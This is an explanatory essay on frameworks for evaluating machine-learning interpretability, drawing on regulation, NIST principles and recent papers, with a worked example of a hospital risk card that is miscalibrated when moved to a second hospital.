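Rudin denies that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, which would explain why the hospital's problem has no general solution. In her view, a radiologist, a judge and a loan officer need different things from a model, and a designer should choose the constraints together with the people who will use it. The evidence supports much of this. The apartment experiments gave different answers for different tasks, and Arenas and colleagues' results depend on which question is asked, even when no people are involved.

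Barbiero and colleagues argue that existing definitions don't tell designers how to build an interpretable model, and they propose a general definition of their own. They conclude that interpretability research is currently ill-posed, meaning that nobody has properly stated the problem researchers are trying to solve. Without an agreed definition, a developer can call a model interpretable by its own standard. Guide Labs, for example, evaluated Steerling-8B using interpretability measures it had devised itself.

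Accuracy also depends on the purpose, since a hospital may care about ranking patients or about exact probabilities. But once the hospital has chosen a measure, it can apply it in the same way to a tree, a points score or a neural network. Rudin's position doesn't rule out a similar measure for interpretability. A hospital could choose a group of readers, a question and a time limit, then count how often the readers answer correctly with each model. It could then compare different families of models, although the result might not apply to other readers or questions.

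A general definition could therefore specify what a researcher must state and measure before claiming that one model is more interpretable than another, without having to produce a single ranking of all models. That would answer part of Barbiero and colleagues' objection while accepting Rudin's point that the ranking can change between domains.

### What law and standards require

Regulators have introduced transparency requirements before researchers have agreed on a framework for interpretation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy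 and known risks.

Article 13 does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

The article doesn't define a degree of interpretability or require a readable model. An opaque model might comply if it has suitable instructions and explanations, and poor instructions might make even a readable model fail to comply. A hospital could probably use either the tree or the points score.

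Technical standards give more guidance on what to consider. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international specification, describes methods for meeting different people's needs for explanation. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its users should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge.

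A second NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguishes explaining how a system produced an output from interpreting what that output means for the user's purpose. A nurse may be able to recalculate a patient's score of 7 without knowing whether it calls for a transfer to intensive care. The four principles would require both of the hospital's models to be understandable to their users, but they provide no common scale for comparing how understandable the models are.

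## What a structured framework for evaluating interpretations needs

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 go further than the NIST principles by specifying tests that an interpretation can fail. Most of these proposals come from research on neural networks, so analysts have to adapt parts of them to models that people can read directly.

### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by comparing a model's answers with a user's. The model *m* turns an input *x* into an output. The user has a way of reasoning about the same cases, *h*, and a translation τ puts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's words. There are then two routes from an input to an answer in the user's words: run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user work out the answer. The model is interpretable to this user if both routes always lead to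 the same answer:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

This property is called inference equivariance. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model receives two numbers about a picture of a 0 or a 1. The first number is 1 if the digit is a one, and the second is 1 if the digit is red. Given 0 and 0, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A user who reads a translation of the input learns that the digit is neither a one nor red, concludes that it is a zero, and also answers "even". But if the translation used the word "one" for both digits, the user would call the zero odd and disagree with the model.

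Interpretability then comes in degrees. For example, a points score with nine yes-or-no features has 512 possible patients. If a user's answer matches the score's for 480 of them, the score is partly interpretable to that user.

The definition leaves open where the user's reasoning comes from. A doctor who relies on medical knowledge expects asthma to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, so the rule that asthma lowers it would fail the test, even though it is short and clear. The same rule would pass if the doctor had read it and could therefore predict what the model will do. The digit example uses what people already know about numbers, but Barbiero and colleagues also allow users to form *h* by studying the model, as scientists form hypotheses. An evaluation needs to allow this, because otherwise only models that match what their users already believe would count as interpretable, and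 nobody could learn anything from them.

Checking every possible input soon becomes impractical, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of comparisons. At ten seconds each, 10 features take about three hours, 20 take four months and 30 take 340 years. Checking a random sample is much faster if certainty isn't necessary. If the user and the model agree on 300 random cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of cases from the same population. We can't draw that conclusion about another population from the same sample.

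Barbiero and colleagues prove that a complete check can avoid this exponential growth if and only if two conditions hold. First, a smaller set of concepts must contain everything in the input that matters for the answer. Second, the translation must be sound, which means that the user and the model apply each concept to the same objects. For example, translating "red" into Latin as "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not.

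Suppose a model reads 30 yes-or-no entries from a patient's file, but its answer depends only on five yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the patient has an infection. The user then needs 32 comparisons, which take about five minutes. Splitting the calculation into parts can also reduce the number of comparisons. Suppose there are ten concepts, and five of them determine one intermediate concept while the other five determine another. If the answer depends only on those two intermediate concepts, the user needs 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 comparisons instead of 1,024.

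Even for a points score or a small tree, whose features already have names, the translation can be sound in one hospital and unsound in another, for instance if the two record diabetes differently.

Even when the final answers agree, the translation may not match what the concepts' names suggest. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose concept "unum" is active for zeros and whose concept "nulla", meaning "zero", is active for ones. If the translation also swaps the words, every answer about odd and even numbers is still right, so someone has to check the concepts separately.

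*The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes a way to test whether a model's concepts match the user's. If an object is changed so that a quantity increases in the user's eyes, the model's score for that quantity should rise too. For example, enlarging an apple should raise its score for "size". How much the score rises doesn't matter, because units are arbitrary. The paper also requires that nothing outside the concepts, such as an image's background, can change the prediction, and that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail this last requirement even if every condition were clear.

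### Explanations as fitted models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for how many would appear significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks, in which common methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

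The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simpler model that an analyst fits to a more complex one. The analyst has to specify a set of questions and how much each matters, the explanations that are allowed, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation *e* is

L(e) = average over the questions of D(true answer, answer according to e)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. For example, the questions could ask how a lender's network would change its score if an applicant's income rose by various amounts. The allowed explanations could be formulas with at most three features. If a formula's answers to three equally important questions are off by 0, 2 and 4 points, its error is 2.

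*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure. Estimation error occurs when the result depends on chance, such as which cases the analyst sampled, or when the analyst runs many tests without correcting for them. Misspecification means even the best allowed explanation fits badly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what the analyst measured and what the analyst claims.

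A model that people can read directly is its own explanation. A statement such as "hypertension adds 4 points" has no error to estimate and no competing explanations, so none of the four failures applies unless somebody misreads the scorecard. But all four can occur when the reader uses the model to draw a conclusion about the world.

| Failure | Explaining an opaque network | Drawing conclusions about the world from a readable model |
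|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the random starting weights | A weight changes with the sample of patients |
| Misspecification | No allowed formula imitates the network well | A straight line stands for y = x² |
| Non-identifiability | Two different parts of the network can each produce the output | 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b* fit the same blood pressure records |
| Mismatch | A concept can be detected in the network, and the analyst claims the network uses it | Patients with asthma died less often in intensive care, and the analyst claims they are safe at home |

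The paper illustrates non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same network, with a small network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Explanations that keep only A, only B, or both all reproduce every output. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the A-only and B-only explanations are the same size.

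Asking another question helps rule out explanations. If an analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that keeps only A. Adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain, because choosing one would be arbitrary.

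**Comparison with random networks.** To find out whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned, the analyst applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies give a result at least as good as the trained network's, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

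The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to detect whether a film review was positive. Every layer gave much better results than guessing, but none differed significantly from the same layer in 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and random layers pass some of it on. Guessing is therefore the right comparison for testing whether a layer contains the information, but random copies are better for testing whether the trained layers added it.

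Random weights don't help much in testing a readable model. A points card with random weights is as easy to read as any other, and the reader would describe it correctly. A more useful comparison is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and refit the model, which the paper also lists as an option.

Suppose an analyst has 100 patients and 200 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with their illness. There is about an even chance that at least one feature, used alone, classifies 65 or more of the patients correctly. A one-question tree built on that feature would be easy to read and might have a plausible medical explanation. If the analyst shuffles the outcomes 100 times and the best one-question tree does at least as well in 50 of the shuffles, the p-value is 51/101, or about 0.5, and the original tree gives no evidence of a real pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*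 warns that judging readable models only by their usefulness on a task, without such a comparison, can produce false discoveries.

### Claims that new data could refute

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three scientific standards for interpretations. An interpretation is falsifiable if a targeted test could show that it is wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the inputs do not alter the finding. It is predictive if it implies what the model will do in untested conditions.

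They give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "El doctor". An analyst finds a unit that is active whenever the model does so. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the unit might detect either doctors or men. In the first case, the model assigns a gender based on profession, which may be an undesirable bias. In the second, it only expresses a gender stated elsewhere in the sentence.

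Both interpretations are reproducible on data like the training data, so repeating the analysis would not distinguish between them. Testing the unit on a sentence about a male nurse could, because the unit should stay inactive if it detects doctors and become active if it detects men.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets them all. They judge concept bottleneck models falsifiable because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves. They rate the same models as only possibly reproducible and not predictive. Methods based on attention, the weights a transformer gives to different positions in a text, fail all three standards. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they don't cover trees, points scores or additive models.

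**Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar strings.** An experiment on small transformers gives a more favourable result for attention. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of them to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules gave the same answers on all the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to close. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "()))" satisfies neither. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the researchers kept strings like this out of the training data.

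All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed how differently they behaved on 1,000 strings for which the rules disagree. For example, 66 networks always followed the counting rule on these strings, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged them by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have misclassified many of the ordinary strings.

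The researchers then asked whether they could have predicted the differences by examining the networks only on ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads whose weights, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, separated the positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. This was true among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks. Single-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

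Li and colleagues found a similar connection in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model has to move "does" to the front. In the training data, the verb that had to move was always both the first auxiliary and the main one. Models with an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary tended to choose that verb in new sentences where it did not come first.

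The heads that predicted whether a network would follow the nesting rule did not always help it do so. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one kind of head became worse at following the rule, but networks with another kind became better. Similarly, the number of fire engines at a fire predicts how much damage there will be, although the engines reduce the damage.

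*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers should specify the causal quantity they are estimating, the interventions they consider, every explanation consistent with the evidence, and the conditions under which a conclusion will transfer. The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. A correlation can be enough to warn users that a network may fail on unfamiliar strings, but improving the network by strengthening some of its heads calls for the stricter standard, because strengthening the wrong kind would make it worse.

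Interventions in the original context can also mislead. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

The experiment shows that an interpretation can predict behaviour in a new context, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks were artificial, the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance, and they could compare hundreds of networks trained for the same task. A hospital usually has one model and doesn't know which rules it might follow. Li and colleagues also expect such analyses to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less.

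### Eight requirements

The proposals overlap, and together they supply most of what an evaluation of an interpretation needs.

| Requirement | What the analyst states or does | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Question and user | Who will use the interpretation, and to answer what | Barbiero and colleagues; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Population | Which cases and conditions it covers | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* |
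| Allowed form | Which explanations are candidates, and how large they may be | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; *The Standard Interpretable Model* |
| Error measure | How to score a wrong answer | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Null comparison | What the same method finds when there is nothing to find | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error, and rival models that fit equally well | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Guidotti and colleagues |
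| Changed context | A prediction for new conditions, and a test of it | Lee and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Withdrawal | The result that would make the analyst give up the interpretation | Lee and colleagues |

Guidotti and colleagues emphasise rival models because equally accurate models may differ in readability or fairness, so comparing them can also improve the choice of model. The withdrawal condition goes slightly beyond its source. Lee and colleagues ask for clear criteria for success or failure when testing a claim, but a model in use also needs criteria that still apply after the test, because medical practice and patients keep changing.

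### The two-hospital card

The points card that hospital B adopted from hospital A shows how the requirements work together. The interpretation to evaluate, printed on the card, is that patients in the high-risk group have a 10% risk of dying and those in the low-risk group have a 2% risk.

The framework needs to specify who will use an interpretation and what question it should answer. For example, doctors who monitor a patient if the risk exceeds a threshold need to know how high the risk is. If they only needed to rank patients, a weaker interpretation would be enough.

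A framework should require an interpretation to state the population it describes. The risks printed on the card describe patients at hospital A who received the treatment the hospital offered when it collected the data. If this were printed on the card, doctors at hospital B would know that nobody had tested the risks there, but they still would not know that the risks are wrong for their patients.

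**Allowed form.** The candidates are points cards that divide patients into two groups and give one risk for each. A doctor can use such a card without a computer, but it cannot show differences in risk within a group. The analyst should state this restriction, because a patient near the boundary may have a risk well below 10%.

The doctors compare risks with a threshold, so they need an error measure that assesses calibration, such as the ratio of observed to predicted deaths.

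A framework needs a **null comparison**. Suppose hospital A fitted the card to 2,000 patients, and 100 of the 1,000 in the high-risk group died, compared with 20 of the 1,000 in the other group. If the hospital shuffled the outcomes among the patients but kept the groups, each group would have about 60 deaths, give or take five. Refitting the card after each shuffle would widen the gap somewhat, because the fitting method would pick up chance patterns, but probably not to 80 deaths, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

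A simple baseline gives every patient the average risk of 6%. Its mean squared error at hospital A is 0.0564, compared with 0.0548 for the card. The card's improvement looks small because most of the error comes from how unpredictable individual deaths are.

**Uncertainty.** With 100 deaths among 1,000 high-risk patients at hospital A, the 95% confidence interval for their risk of death is about 8% to 12%. This interval doesn't include the 5% risk at hospital B because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling patients at hospital A. More data from hospital A would narrow the interval without making it apply to hospital B.

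The analyst should also look for other cards that predict equally well, and report how many patients they would put in a different group.

**Changed context.** The card predicts that 6% of patients will die, or 30 out of 500 at hospital B, but the hospital should expect about 15 deaths. If the printed risks were right, the chance of so few deaths would be less than 1%, so 500 patients can be enough to reveal an error this large. Showing that a card is well calibrated takes far more patients, because small errors are harder to rule out.

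At hospital B, the card also predicts less accurately than the simple alternative of giving everyone the hospital's average risk of 3%. The printed risks have a mean squared error of 0.0300, compared with 0.0291 for the average. With the correct risks of 5% and 1%, the card's error would be 0.0287.

**Withdrawal.** Hospital B could decide in advance to stop using the printed risks if fewer than 20 or more than 40 of its next 500 patients die. If the risks were right, it would still withdraw them by chance about 5% of the time. At its actual death rate, the hospital would have nearly a 90% chance of withdrawing them after those 500 patients. It could keep using the card to rank patients, because ranking is a separate interpretation with a different test.

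Hospital A could meet the first six requirements without learning anything about the death rate at hospital B. Only the test in a changed context shows the error, but it doesn't show the cause. Hospital B's low number of deaths could come from better treatment or from recording milder cases under the same names. Doctors would need other evidence to tell which, such as a comparison of treatment and record-keeping at the two hospitals.

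### Cost, different users and gaming

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that its checks require little enough computation to be practical even for large networks. Analysts can reuse recorded activity instead of retraining the network, and 20 random copies are enough for a basic test. A shuffle test of a readable model does require refitting the model for each shuffle. If finding an optimal tree takes an hour, 20 shuffles take 20 hours, which is still reasonable for a model that a hospital will use for years.

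The test in a changed context is harder to do quickly. It requires outcomes from the new place, so a small hospital that treats 500 such patients a year would have to wait a year for the result above. Testing whether users understand an interpretation also requires recruiting people. This time and effort is easier to justify for a model that affects treatment than for exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

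**Different users.** Rudin's objection that no single definition suits every domain also applies to a fixed list of requirements. *The Standard Interpretable Model* addresses this by letting the assumptions about the user vary, and compares this to geometry, where different postulates give different but consistent systems. An evaluation for doctors and one for patients can therefore follow the same steps and reach different verdicts. For instance, a doctor may want to know a patient's risk, while the patient wants to know how to reduce it, which neither of them can learn from the card.

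But a formal description of a user leaves out much of what matters in practice. The paper's user has a fixed vocabulary, whereas doctors learn new terms and may understand a model better after a month of using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes from its framework any study of what people understand, so an explanation could have no error by its measure and still confuse every reader. Testing whether people understand an explanation requires experiments like the one with apartment prices, and their results may not hold for other readers.

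If analysts are free to choose the question, the allowed explanations and the error measure, they can choose ones that favour their own model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework does not prevent this. The framework only requires analysts to report their choices, so that readers can see, for example, that an explanation came out best because the analyst considered just three candidates. Analysts can't, however, make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions, because dropping questions never reduces the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

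Fixing the measures in advance for everyone creates a different problem, because a model could meet them and still be hard to understand or give wrong risks. If a regulator accepted any tree with at most ten leaves, a developer could meet the limit by hiding the complexity in features such as the weighted sum of 19 loan characteristics. Requiring concepts that users and the model apply in the same way would make this harder. If the regulator fixed a minimum ROC-AUC, the card could pass at hospital B even if every risk printed on it were wrong.

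Researchers in other fields have dealt with similar problems by registering their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same for interpretability. A regulator could go further and choose the new context after the developer has submitted the interpretation and its withdrawal condition. The developer then couldn't tune the model to the test, but might make the interpretation so vague that no result would contradict it. For example, "high-risk patients need attention" would hold at both hospitals but wouldn't tell a doctor whom to monitor.
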